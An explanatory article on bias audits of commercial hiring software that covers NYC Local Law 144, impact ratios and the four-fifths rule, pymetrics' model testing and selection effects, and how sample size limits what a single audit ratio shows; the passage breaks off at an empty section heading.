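# Bias audits of commercial AI systems: what a one-off audit can and cannot establish about discrimination

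## What a bias audit is and what it looks for

A bias audit is a documented test of whether a system treats or affects legally protected groups differently. Companies that sell software for screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, targeting advertisements and matching faces to photographs often tell customers that it has passed such a test. Most public audits are of hiring software, because New York City has required employers to publish them since July 2023.

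For example, a woman applies for a job as a claims analyst at an insurance company in Manhattan by uploading her résumé to the company's careers page. A program compares it with the job description and scores it 71 out of 100. The recruiter has 900 applications and looks only at those that score 75 or more, so nobody calls her.

Four parties are involved. The vendor is the software company that built the program and sells it to many employers. The insurer is the deployer, which means it uses the program to make decisions about people. An auditor, who should be independent of both companies, compares the program's scores across groups of applicants. The applicant sees neither her score nor the cut-off and cannot know how the program scored anyone else, so she cannot tell whether her sex or race affected her score.

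### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law has two separate ideas of discrimination, and an audit may look for either.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. If the program gives the analyst's résumé 71 points under the name Laura but would give it 76 under the name Mark, that is disparate treatment. The protection covers everyone, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held unanimously that the same standard of evidence applies to everyone who brings such a claim, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes.

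Disparate impact is the legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification. Suppose a hiring program never sees a name or a sex, but takes the same points off every applicant with a gap of more than six months between jobs. If more of the women who apply have gaps, perhaps because they took time out to raise children, fewer women get through, whether or not anyone intended it. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), the relevant provisions of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, have for decades barred employment practices that create "unjustified barriers" by race, sex and some other traits. An employer with a good enough reason for the rule about gaps may therefore keep it.

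A program can show either problem without the other. With the rule about gaps, swapping the names on résumés would never change a score. Suppose instead that the program takes five points off every résumé with a woman's name, but the women who apply to this insurer have more experience than the men. The two effects can cancel, so that men and women get through at the same rate. An auditor who compares only the rates would then find nothing, although every woman scored lower than a man with the same résumé would have. So a vendor's statement that its product "has been tested for bias" means little unless the vendor says which kind of bias it tested for and how.

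### Selection rates, impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

Most published hiring audits look for disparate impact, and they do it with two divisions. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the system recommends or advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 analysis of 116 published New York audits, give a simple case. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

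- selection rate for men: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5
- selection rate for women: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4
- impact ratio for women: 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

The men's ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1. The group with the highest selection rate always has a ratio of 1, and no group can have a higher ratio, so the lowest ratio is the figure to look for in an audit.

The four-fifths rule, a US enforcement rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a shortfall large enough to prompt scrutiny. The ratio for the women in the example is exactly 0.8. Had the tool advanced 39 of them, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold.

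The rule is not the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues point out. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 may have a lawful justification, and one with a ratio of 0.9 may still be treating individual applicants differently because of their race. The ratio also doesn't reflect how many people it was calculated from, which matters a great deal.

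The impact ratio compares selection rates, so it can hide a large gap in rejection rates when a tool advances nearly everyone. If a tool advances 95 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.84, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but the tool has rejected four times as many women as men (20 versus 5).

Some tools only score people and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, New York replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group whose scores lie above the median of everyone in the sample. An auditor can calculate this without a list of selected applicants. It is a rather crude substitute, though, because if an employer interviews only the top tenth, one group can get almost all of the interviews even when two groups have the same scoring rate.

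The federal standing of the four-fifths rule is now uncertain. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, on the ground that they pressed employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. By October the EEOC had submitted a proposal for White House review that would withdraw its guidance, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York auditors still compute impact ratios the same way, because the city wrote the formula into its own rule, but it is now less clear what a federal official would do about a low ratio.

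### Four kinds of evidence

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) separates retrospective audits, which evaluate what a system has already done, from prospective audits, which an auditor can run before release or on cases that have not yet arisen. It also distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs, from access that lets the auditor inspect the system itself. For bias audits, it helps to sort them by the evidence they use, because that evidence determines what an auditor can find out.

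**Code and development process.** The auditor reads the program, the list of inputs, the description of the training data and the developers' notes on what they checked. This can show whether the developers gave the system a protected characteristic, or something that stands in for one, and what care they took. Cen and Alur, who favour black-box access as the minimum for any audit, concede that it cannot reveal developers' intentions or show whether they followed good practice. Reading the code, however, does not show outcomes. An auditor may learn from it that the insurer's program penalises gaps between jobs, but not how many women the program turned away.

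When an audit uses records of real decisions, the auditor sorts the applicants the system has assessed by group and compares the groups' selection rates. This shows whether the groups fared differently in practice. The comparison covers only the people who applied, and their qualifications may differ between groups, so a low ratio of one group's selection rate to another's does not by itself reveal the cause.

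In a **paired test**, the auditor submits the same application twice, changing only a name or another personal detail, to learn whether that detail alters the result. Social scientists used this method on human employers long before anyone used it on software. In the best-known case, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés that were identical except for names suggesting a Black or a white applicant. The résumés with Black-sounding names drew fewer calls (described in Balakrishnan 2022, *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, a summary of a paper by Briana Vecchione, Karen Levy and Solon Barocas). A paired test directly checks for disparate treatment, but it would miss the rule about gaps because both résumés have the same gap.

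**Accuracy on a labelled set.** The auditor runs the system on cases whose right answers are already known and compares the error rates between groups. Joy Buolamwini's 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software used this method and found error rates of up to 34% for women of colour and 0.8% for white men. The method suits faces, where somebody can say for certain what the right answer was, but it suits hiring much less well, because no one knows which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

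The four methods complement each other, and a thorough auditor might use them all, but a company that announces a bias audit has usually used only one. In New York, that is nearly always a comparison of rates, because the law requires that comparison.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or a promotion in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The New York City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began to enforce it on July 5, 2023. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the details.

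The statute covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. DCWP narrowed this by defining "substantially" to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, weights it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. The insurer's program qualifies because a score below 75 rules an applicant out. If the recruiter instead gave the score and her own reading of each résumé equal weight, and never used the score to overrule her own conclusions, the program would fall outside the law and need no audit. The law also does not cover software that searches a résumé bank for people to approach, because those people have not applied for a specific position.

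The auditor must be independent. This excludes anyone who helped to build, distribute or use the tool, anyone employed by its vendor or by an employer that wants to use it, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its published answers to common questions, a vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer, not the vendor, is responsible for having one.

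At a minimum the auditor must calculate the rates and ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two. The combinations can bring out a gap that the broader categories hide. DCWP's rule contains a worked example in which a vendor hands over records from several employers that used its résumé screener. These are some of the invented results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
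|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The tool looks almost perfectly even when people are compared by sex alone. The only impact ratio below 0.8 is in the combined categories, and it is based on 17 people. They make up less than 2% of the data, and an auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a category that small, but must give a reason and still report the category's numbers and rate.

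The city law's categories do not include age, disability or pregnancy, although each has long been a ground of discrimination in hiring. The city took its categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the race and sex of their workers to the EEOC each year. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), the EEOC voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026, to end the report. Because the city law defines its categories as those that employers are "required" to report federally, the city may have to amend the wording to remove doubt about whether the categories still apply.

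Employers must repeat the audit every year and post a summary on the employment section of their website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each category, and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The auditor may use data other than the employer's own records only under certain conditions. Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available, but the employer need not offer one.

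Local Law 144 does not set a pass mark. DCWP's second worked example concerns a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Four of its seven racial and ethnic categories have impact ratios below 0.8. Among Asian women, 3 of 12 score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. DCWP tells employers that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", so an employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without breaching it. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and DCWP refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The fines under Local Law 144, up to $1,500 a violation, are for using a tool without an audit or failing to give notice.

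An employer can comply with the law by providing a table of numbers, whatever the numbers are, but some of the press thought it required more. Gerchick and colleagues quote coverage from the summer of 2023 that said companies would have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

The claims analyst can look up that table. Suppose she finds an audit dated the previous October, with an impact ratio of 0.98 for women. She applied for one job at one company five months after the audit, and the program gave her 71 points. What can she or anyone else conclude from a single audit result from one date?

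## How vendors test their own systems for unequal outcomes

The vendor may have tested the program that scored the claims analyst for bias long before anyone published a table about it. Some vendors test each model during development and sell only the ones that pass. A vendor can see much more than an outside auditor, including the versions it discarded, but it also chooses the data and the cut-off and decides when to stop testing.

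The best-documented case is pymetrics, a startup that screens applicants with short computer games. In 2020 it opened its code and documents to researchers at Northeastern University, who described its process in two papers. They wrote *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) with pymetrics staff, and *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues) on their own. The assessment company Harver later bought pymetrics and promoted it for "mitigating multiple forms of bias through an audited AI platform".

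### How pymetrics builds and tests a model

Suppose the insurer asks pymetrics for a model to screen claims analysts. A pymetrics job analyst and the insurer work out what counts as good performance. The insurer's best analysts then play twelve games adapted from psychological studies. Nobody wins or loses, because the games are meant to record how people play. In the version that Wilson and colleagues examined, pymetrics turned each record into 64 measurements.

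It then assembles three sets of players:

| Set | Who is in it | Typical size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| In group | The employer's best people in that job | 50–100 | Training the model |
| Out group | Past players, chosen to approximate likely applicants | Not given | Training the model |
| Bias group | Past players who stated their sex and race | More than 10,000 | Comparing models and testing the result |

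The model learns only from the first two sets. It picks out the habits of play that distinguish the insurer's best analysts from other people, and it gives a new applicant a high score if she plays like those analysts. Neither training set contains anyone's race or sex, so the model can't use them directly.

To test a model, pymetrics runs it on the bias group and divides the lowest pass rate by the highest, once across the two sexes and once across five racial and ethnic groups. The model fails if either ratio is below the four-fifths threshold.

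Employers receive the scores in three bands. Applicants at or above the 70th percentile are usually "highly recommended", those between the 50th and the 70th are "recommended", and the rest are not recommended. Employers could use either boundary as a cut-off, so pymetrics requires a ratio of at least 0.8 at both.

Pymetrics's software tries many combinations of the 64 measurements to find a model that predicts well and has a small gap between groups. It uses the bias group's ratio at the 70th percentile to guide the search. The data scientist can also see which measurements are correlated with sex or race and remove the worst by hand. If two models are equally valid, the data scientist is supposed to choose the one with less estimated bias, according to company documentation quoted by Wilson and colleagues. If no model passes, the job analyst may go back to the insurer to reconsider who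 counts as a top performer. If that does not help, pymetrics abandons the model.

The software does not prevent a careless employee from uploading an untested model, so pymetrics has the data scientist fill in a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second data scientist reviews it before release. The company says that after launch it repeats the test on actual applicants and replaces any model that fails. The Northeastern team confirmed that the code ran the pre-launch test as the documents described, but did not examine the later checks.

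### What a passing result guarantees

A pass means that no group's pass rate was less than 80% of the highest group's, on one set of past players and at two cut-offs. That has some value, because if the insurer's best analysts are nearly all white men, a model that looked for more people like them could easily fail. When Wilson and colleagues fed the system similarly skewed employee data, they could not get a biased model past the check.

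The guarantee does not cover every cut-off an employer might choose. In the one model the researchers studied in detail, the ratio stayed above 0.8 for cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. If the insurer interviewed only the top tenth of applicants, the guarantee from pymetrics would not apply.

The test also does not cover combinations of race and sex. It compares women with men, and Black players with white players, but not Black women with white men. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in testing combinations, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that federal rules did not set might have given someone grounds to sue. New York's law has since required auditors to report results for these combinations.

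A good ratio also doesn't show that the games identify good claims analysts, since a program that scored people at random would have a ratio close to 1. pymetrics does set a minimum for accuracy, and the model in the study correctly distinguished top employees from the comparison pool 72% of the time. But that figure measures how well the model recognises people who resemble the current staff, not whether the applicants it recommends go on to do the job well.

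*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) points out that when a vendor keeps every ratio above 0.8, its customers do not have to show that the product is valid, meaning that it measures something relevant to the job. The Uniform Guidelines require employers to show this only if a selection test has a disparate impact. Employers may still ask for the evidence, since they presumably want capable staff.

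Finally, the test covers only the vendor's own step. The insurer may put the recommended applicants through another company's résumé screener. If women pass the games at 0.85 times the men's rate, and the remaining women pass the screener at 0.85 times the remaining men's rate, each vendor can report a ratio above the threshold, but the women's ratio over both steps is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes how vendors of different components may each aim for a different definition of fairness, so that the combined system meets none of them. The employer is legally responsible for the result but usually cannot inspect how each vendor's system contributed to it.

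### Whether applicants resemble the people in the test

The ratio from the bias group will hold for the insurer's applicants only if they play the games much as the bias group did. pymetrics gives each protected group an equal share of the bias group, which ensures enough people in each to compare, but the Black women who apply to be claims analysts in Manhattan may still play differently from the Black women in the database.

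Wilson and colleagues saw two reasons for doubt. One is that the bias group contains only people who chose to answer a survey about their sex and race. pymetrics says that over 75% of players answer it, and it compared its records with those of four clients to see whether the rest were different. About 5,600 people appeared in both sets of records. Across demographic groups, they were more willing to give their sex and race to pymetrics than to the employer. This is mildly reassuring, but the sex and race of people who told neither company remain unknown.

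The other reason is that everyone in the bias group once applied for a job with some earlier client. pymetrics matches the group to a new job by language, the kind of device people played on and occasionally region. Wilson and colleagues do not mention matching by occupation, and in 2020 the company's models covered jobs in 16 of the 23 major occupational groups that the US government recognises. The test for claims analysts may therefore rest largely on people who wanted quite different work.

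Published audits allow a rough check on whether applicants resemble the people a vendor expected. If they do, about half of them should score above the 50th percentile. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary for employers that comes with a July 2025 audit, gives figures for 283,256 applicants of known sex who played the games in 2024. It reports that 54.5% of the men and 54.0% of the women scored above the 50th percentile, close to the expected half. These figures are averages over many employers and jobs, so a poor match at one employer could easily go unnoticed.

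The results for Harver's other main product look very different. *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), by the Iowa auditing firm BABL AI, covers 282 applicants of known sex from April and May 2025. The cut-off was the 46th percentile "of the population", so about 54% should have passed, but 88% did. The applicants were not much like that population, whatever it was. The women's impact ratio was 0.92, well above the threshold, but the tool turned away 15% of the women and 7% of the men. If the cut-off had passed only half of these applicants, the ratio might have been quite different.

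There is experimental evidence that a fairness result may not hold when the population changes. In *D-Hacking* (2024), Black, Gillis and Hall trained four types of model to limit the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions, then tested them on people from another place. Using census data on income, they trained the models in California and tested them there and in Tennessee. Using mortgage records, they trained the models on central Boston and tested them on a more rural area nearby. In all eight comparisons, the gap was wider in the new place.

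The models' ranking also changed between states. In California, a support vector machine, the type of model pymetrics uses, had the smallest gap, at 3.3 percentage points. In Tennessee its gap was 11.5 points, compared with 9.7 for a logistic regression. A vendor that chose the fairest model in California would therefore not have had the fairest one for Tennessee. Income and mortgage data differ from assessment-game data, so the size of the change may not carry over to hiring.

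Pymetrics seems to accept this point. Its white paper, *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence*, gives the effect of the applicant pool as the reason for checking models again after launch. Those checks are the right response, since they test the model on actual applicants. But they come after the model has already screened people, and replacing the model does not help the applicants it wrongly turned away.

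### Why trying many models flatters the result

Any test on a limited number of people involves some luck, so a vendor that tests many models and keeps the one with the best ratio is partly selecting for luck. That luck would not carry over to the next set of applicants, even if they were exactly like the bias group.

Suppose a vendor builds five models. Over many thousands of applicants each of them would pass 50% of men and 36% of women, a ratio of 0.72, so none of them ought to clear the threshold. The vendor tests each on 100 men and 100 women and might get these results:

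| Model | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio in the test | Ratio in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 33 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| B | 52 | 35 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| C | 51 | 38 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| D | 47 | 39 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| E | 50 | 34 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The vendor sells model D and reports a ratio of 0.83. Every number in the report is correct, but D is no fairer than the other four models.

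A single model of this kind has roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching 0.8 in such a test. The chance that at least one model reaches it is nearly 80% with five models and about 95% with ten. These figures assume that the models' results are independent. When a vendor tests its models on the same people, the results are partly correlated, so the chance of at least one false pass is lower in practice, but it still rises with every extra model.

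Black and colleagues call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps reanalysing data until something looks statistically significant. D-hacking needn't be deliberate. A vendor honestly trying hard to find a fair model can fool itself in the same way as one that only wants a presentable number.

To demonstrate this, they randomly split two sets of lending data into training and test portions ten times, and retrained their four types of model on each split. On the Boston mortgage data, the logistic regression had the largest average gap between men and women, 20 percentage points, about twice that of the others. But on its best split the gap was 6.7 points, smaller than any other model's on the same split, so anyone who saw only that split would have chosen it as the fairest. On a set of German credit records, the logistic regression again had the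 largest average gap, 9.2 points, but its gap was only 0.8 points on its best split.

The conditions for d-hacking exist at pymetrics because, in the process that Wilson and colleagues describe, the same bias group is used to guide the search for a model and to produce the final result. The group's size limits how much a model can benefit from chance. If 10,000 people are split evenly among five racial groups, each group has about 2,000, and with a cutoff at the 70th percentile, chance typically shifts the ratio of pass rates by about 0.04. A model with a true ratio of 0.77 could well pass the test, but one with a true ratio of 0.6 almost certainly could not. A vendor with only a few hundred test subjects lacks this protection, because chance can shift the ratio much further in a small sample.

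Vendors still have good reason to search for fairer models, because models of nearly equal accuracy often differ in how they affect different groups. Black and colleagues agree that developers should take advantage of this, and some lenders search for alternative models for that reason. But a search finds both models that are fairer and models that only scored well by chance, and vendors can't distinguish them using the same test that guided the search.

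A second test can, if the vendor sets aside a group of people who play no part in choosing the model and tests the final choice on them once. Model D would have about a one-in-four chance of passing again. Black and colleagues recommend several measures of this kind. Developers should repeat fairness tests over many splits of the data and report the range of results, as they already do for accuracy. They should also record every analysis they ran before settling on a model, and say in advance which test will count. Vendors that sell to many kinds of customer should give each one a simple tool for testing the model on its own data. Regulators could go further and test models on a population that the developer has never seen. They would have to keep changing the test set, because even a hidden one becomes less reliable if developers can test against it repeatedly.

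Courts have long expected people who allege disparate impact to show that the disparity is not just chance. Black and colleagues also argue that a company claiming its model is fair should face the same demand. This seems reasonable, since the company has data that the applicant lacks.

### What vendors disclose

Vendors used to disclose very little about how they tested for unequal outcomes. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments, including their white papers and recorded webinars. Fifteen mentioned bias at least in the abstract, sometimes meaning only the bias of human recruiters. Seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact in their own products, and three of those, HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics, mentioned the four-fifths rule. One vendor claimed that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable." The researchers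 found no claim about bias from Harver, which now owns pymetrics. Most of the websites did not make clear whether the vendor had validated its assessments.

The survey covered only what companies published online, so some may have been doing more in private. It is also seven years old, and New York's law has since given vendors a reason to publish numbers. The larger vendors now do, though their numbers measure different things.

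Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI* page reports a March 2026 audit of its matching model. The audit used more than 29 million assessments from 2024 and 2025 of people who had stated their own sex or race, and the model passed in all three areas the auditor examined. With a sample that large, chance has little effect on the results for the larger groups. But an employer cannot tell from this total how the model treats its own applicants.

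Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an outside analysis from March 2026 of a tool that grades applicants from A to D. The data come from people who applied for jobs at Workday itself, in the New York area, over six months. The analysis included only the five job profiles with the most applications and left out anyone who had not given their sex or race. It found no evidence of disparate impact. Workday correctly warns that the results are specific to its own use of the tool and may differ elsewhere, so a hospital or a warehouse operator can learn little from them.

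Workday's *Demystifying AI in Hiring* also offers a more general assurance that the company's AI does not use characteristics such as race, age or disability. That is relevant to disparate treatment, but it does not rule out disparate impact, as the rule about gaps between jobs showed.

HireVue, which analyses video interviews and games, says that each employer's use of the product was analysed separately for its 2023 bias report and that the published tables combined the results (HireVue, 2023). An employer that wants to know about its own applicants should therefore ask for its separate analysis.

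The two Harver audits from 2025 show how far a published audit can depend on the vendor's own testing. In both, Harver ran the tests, and BABL AI checked its methods, documents and samples of its data. Both verdicts were "PASS", meaning that Harver's testing met BABL AI's criteria. Under those criteria, the vendor must explain any ratio below 0.8, but such a ratio does not by itself cause a fail. In the disparate-impact part of the audit, the vendor does not have to state how many models it tried first, so d-hacking could go unnoticed.

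BABL AI states in its reports that the audits did not certify the products as "bias-free". In its summary for employers, however, pymetrics concludes that the audit requirements ensure its tools are "fair and unbiased". An employer who read only the summary would see a stronger claim than the auditor made.

### Tests of general language models

A vendor can also build a hiring tool on a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The model's developer doesn't know which jobs the model will screen for or where an employer will set the cut-off, so the developer can't calculate a selection rate in advance. Developers have used other tests instead.

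One test vendors use is a set of questions about stereotypes, the best known being the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). A question in this style might describe an older man and a younger man who have both applied for a programming job, and ask which of them is bad with computers. The description gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is that there is no way to know, and a model that regularly picks the older man is relying on a stereotype. A second version adds evidence that points to one of them, for instance that the younger man had trouble logging in. This tests whether the model still picks the older man when the evidence points to the younger one. It also catches models that score well on the first version by always answering that there is no way to know.

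Developers can also test whether a model responds differently depending on the user's name. They send it the same request from "Laura" and from "Mark", such as one for advice on asking for a raise, and compare the replies. This paired test examines how the model treats its user, whereas a paired test of a hiring tool examines how the tool rates applicants, who are not its users.

Neither test yields an impact ratio. A model could answer every question about the two programmers correctly and still give lower scores to résumés with gaps, especially if the employer instructs it to look for steady employment. An insurer that uses a language model to rank applicants for claims analyst jobs would still have to run it on real applications and compare the groups' selection rates.

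## What an impact ratio can show at a given sample size

Suppose the insurer runs its language model on 240 real applications. The model advances 100 of the 200 men (50%) and 16 of the 40 women (40%). The women's impact ratio is 0.8, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. Advancing one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.85, and advancing one fewer would have lowered it to 0.75.

The ratio describes exactly what happened to those 240 people. But the insurer also wants to know how the model will treat the next few thousand applicants, and for that purpose the 240 are only a sample. Another 40 women, equally qualified overall, could have produced quite a different ratio.

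### The margin of error around a ratio

A confidence interval gives the range of long-run ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio so that halving and doubling count as equally large changes. On an ordinary scale, 0.5 is closer to 1 than 2 is, but on a logarithmic scale both are the same distance from 1.

The auditor starts with the standard error, which measures how much the logarithm typically varies by chance from one sample to another:

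SE = √(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n)

- m is the number of men who applied, and a is the number of them selected.
- n is the number of women who applied, and b is the number of them selected.

For the insurer, the standard error is √(1/100 − 1/200 + 1/16 − 1/40), or about 0.206. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 0.404 on the logarithmic scale. To convert this to ordinary ratios, the auditor raises e (about 2.718) to the power 0.404, which gives 1.50. Dividing and multiplying the impact ratio of 0.8 by 1.50 gives an interval from 0.53 to 1.20.

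If auditors calculated intervals this way for many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run ratio. The insurer's interval is too wide to be much use, because the model might advance women at barely half the men's rate or might slightly favour women.

More data narrows the interval, but slowly. Ten times as many applicants reduce the standard error only to about a third. In this table the selection rates stay at 50% and 40%, and z is a measure of statistical significance:

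| Men | Women | Impact ratio | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.53–1.20 | 1.16 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.70–0.91 | 3.65 |
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.77–0.83 | 11.6 |

The smaller group causes most of the uncertainty. If the insurer had a million male applicants and still only 40 women, the interval would run from 0.55 to 1.17, hardly narrower than before. The interval can also be wide when a tool selects few people, even from large groups. If a tool advances 40 of 2,000 men and 30 of 2,000 women, the ratio is 0.75 and the interval is 0.47 to 1.20, about as wide as the insurer's.

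A reader can usually work out the interval from a published New York summary, even if the auditor has not.

### Testing a gap for significance

A significance test starts from the assumption that the tool selects both groups at the same long-run rate, and asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study of about four million applications that pymetrics screened, use a common version called the two-sample pooled z-test:

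z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/m + 1/n))

- p₁ is the men's selection rate, and p₂ is the women's.
- p is the selection rate of all the applicants together, which is why the test is called "pooled".
- m and n are again the numbers of men and women who applied.

The numerator is the gap, and the denominator is the size of gap that chance typically produces. For the insurer, p is 116 ÷ 240, or 0.483, and z is 0.10 ÷ 0.0866, or 1.16. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. The insurer's result is not significant, since a fair tool would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four.

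Passing the four-fifths rule in a small sample does not show that a tool is fair. Suppose a tool's long-run selection rates are 50% for men and 35% for women, a ratio of 0.7. If the audit sample included 40 women and the rate for men in the sample was 50%, the tool would pass by selecting 16 or more of the women, which would happen about three times in ten. With 400 women, it would pass about one time in fifty.

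The significance test does no better at this size. With 200 men and 40 women, it would detect the gap between 50% and 35% only about four times in ten. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real gap a test's power, and they often aim for 80%. The insurer would need about 150 women to reach that.

A small sample can also suggest a disparity where none exists. If the tool's long-run rate were 50% for both sexes, and the men in the audit came out at 50%, the ratio for a sample of 40 women would still fall below 0.8 about one time in thirteen.

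### Why the two tests disagree

The four-fifths rule measures how large a gap is, whereas a significance test measures how hard it would be to explain by chance. The invented results in DCWP's rule for New York auditors, some of which appeared earlier, happen to contain a disagreement in each direction. Both groups here are compared with white men:

| Group | Applicants | Impact ratio | 95% interval | z | Below 0.8? | Significant? |
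|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native American women | 17 | 0.789 | 0.44–1.40 | 0.89 | Yes | No |
| Black men | 226 | 0.806 | 0.67–0.96 | 2.45 | No | Yes |

Checking only for ratios below 0.8 would flag the Native American women but not the Black men, although the evidence of a real gap is much stronger for the Black men.

In small samples, one or two hiring decisions can change the result of the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, a ratio of 0.67. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. They point out that a second firm with the same rates but 100 applicants of each sex has stronger evidence of a gap. Even then, the z-statistic is only 1.63, below the usual threshold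 for statistical significance.

In very large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. In the pymetrics summary for 2024, the pass rates of men and women differed by half a percentage point, a ratio of 0.99. If about half of the 283,256 applicants were women, z is roughly 2.7, so the gap is statistically significant, though few people would call it serious. Raghavan and Kim note that a significant result can reflect the size of the sample as much as discrimination, and that courts therefore also consider the size of the gap.

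Different significance tests can also give conflicting results. The z-test uses an approximation that works poorly when the numbers are small, which Fisher's exact test avoids. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, cite a 2016 case against San Francisco in which one side's expert used Fisher's test and found no significant disparity. The other side's expert found a significant disparity using a chi-squared test, which is equivalent to the z-test for two groups.

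### Comparing everyone with the most selected group

When some groups are small, one group often has the highest selection rate by chance, which makes the other groups look worse off than they are.

Suppose a tool selects half of every group in the long run, and one group has only 20 applicants. About one time in eight, the tool will select 13 or more of them, a rate of at least 65%. Any group with a 50% selection rate then has an impact ratio of 0.77 or less. If all seven of New York's racial and ethnic categories had 20 applicants each, the highest rate would typically be about 65% and the lowest about 35%. The lowest ratio would be around 0.54, even though the tool treats every group alike. With 2,000 applicants in each category, the lowest ratio would be about 0.94.

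Choosing the comparison group after seeing the results also undermines the z-test. The 1.96 threshold gives a 5% false positive rate only if the auditor chose the two groups in advance. If seven groups have the same true selection rate, the gap between the highest and lowest observed rates will exceed 1.96 standard errors far more often than 5% of the time.

New York's exclusion for categories with less than 2% of the data removes some of the groups whose selection rates are high by chance. Auditors differ over which groups may serve as the comparison. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of the audits they examined had impact ratios above 1, which would be impossible if every auditor had divided by the highest rate.

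In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of Eticas.ai, a company that sells bias audits, want the city to drop the 2% exclusion. Native American men and women each make up about 0.1% of New York's population, so an audit that reflected the city would nearly always leave them out, and the law would not protect some of the people it is meant for.

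A percentage is the wrong test of whether a group is large enough. In Eightfold's audit of 29 million assessments, a group with 1% of the data would have 290,000 assessments, plenty for a precise ratio, but in an audit of 200 people, a group with 5% has only ten people. Setting a minimum number of people would make more sense, as would publishing every ratio with its confidence interval.

### Testing many groups and many jobs

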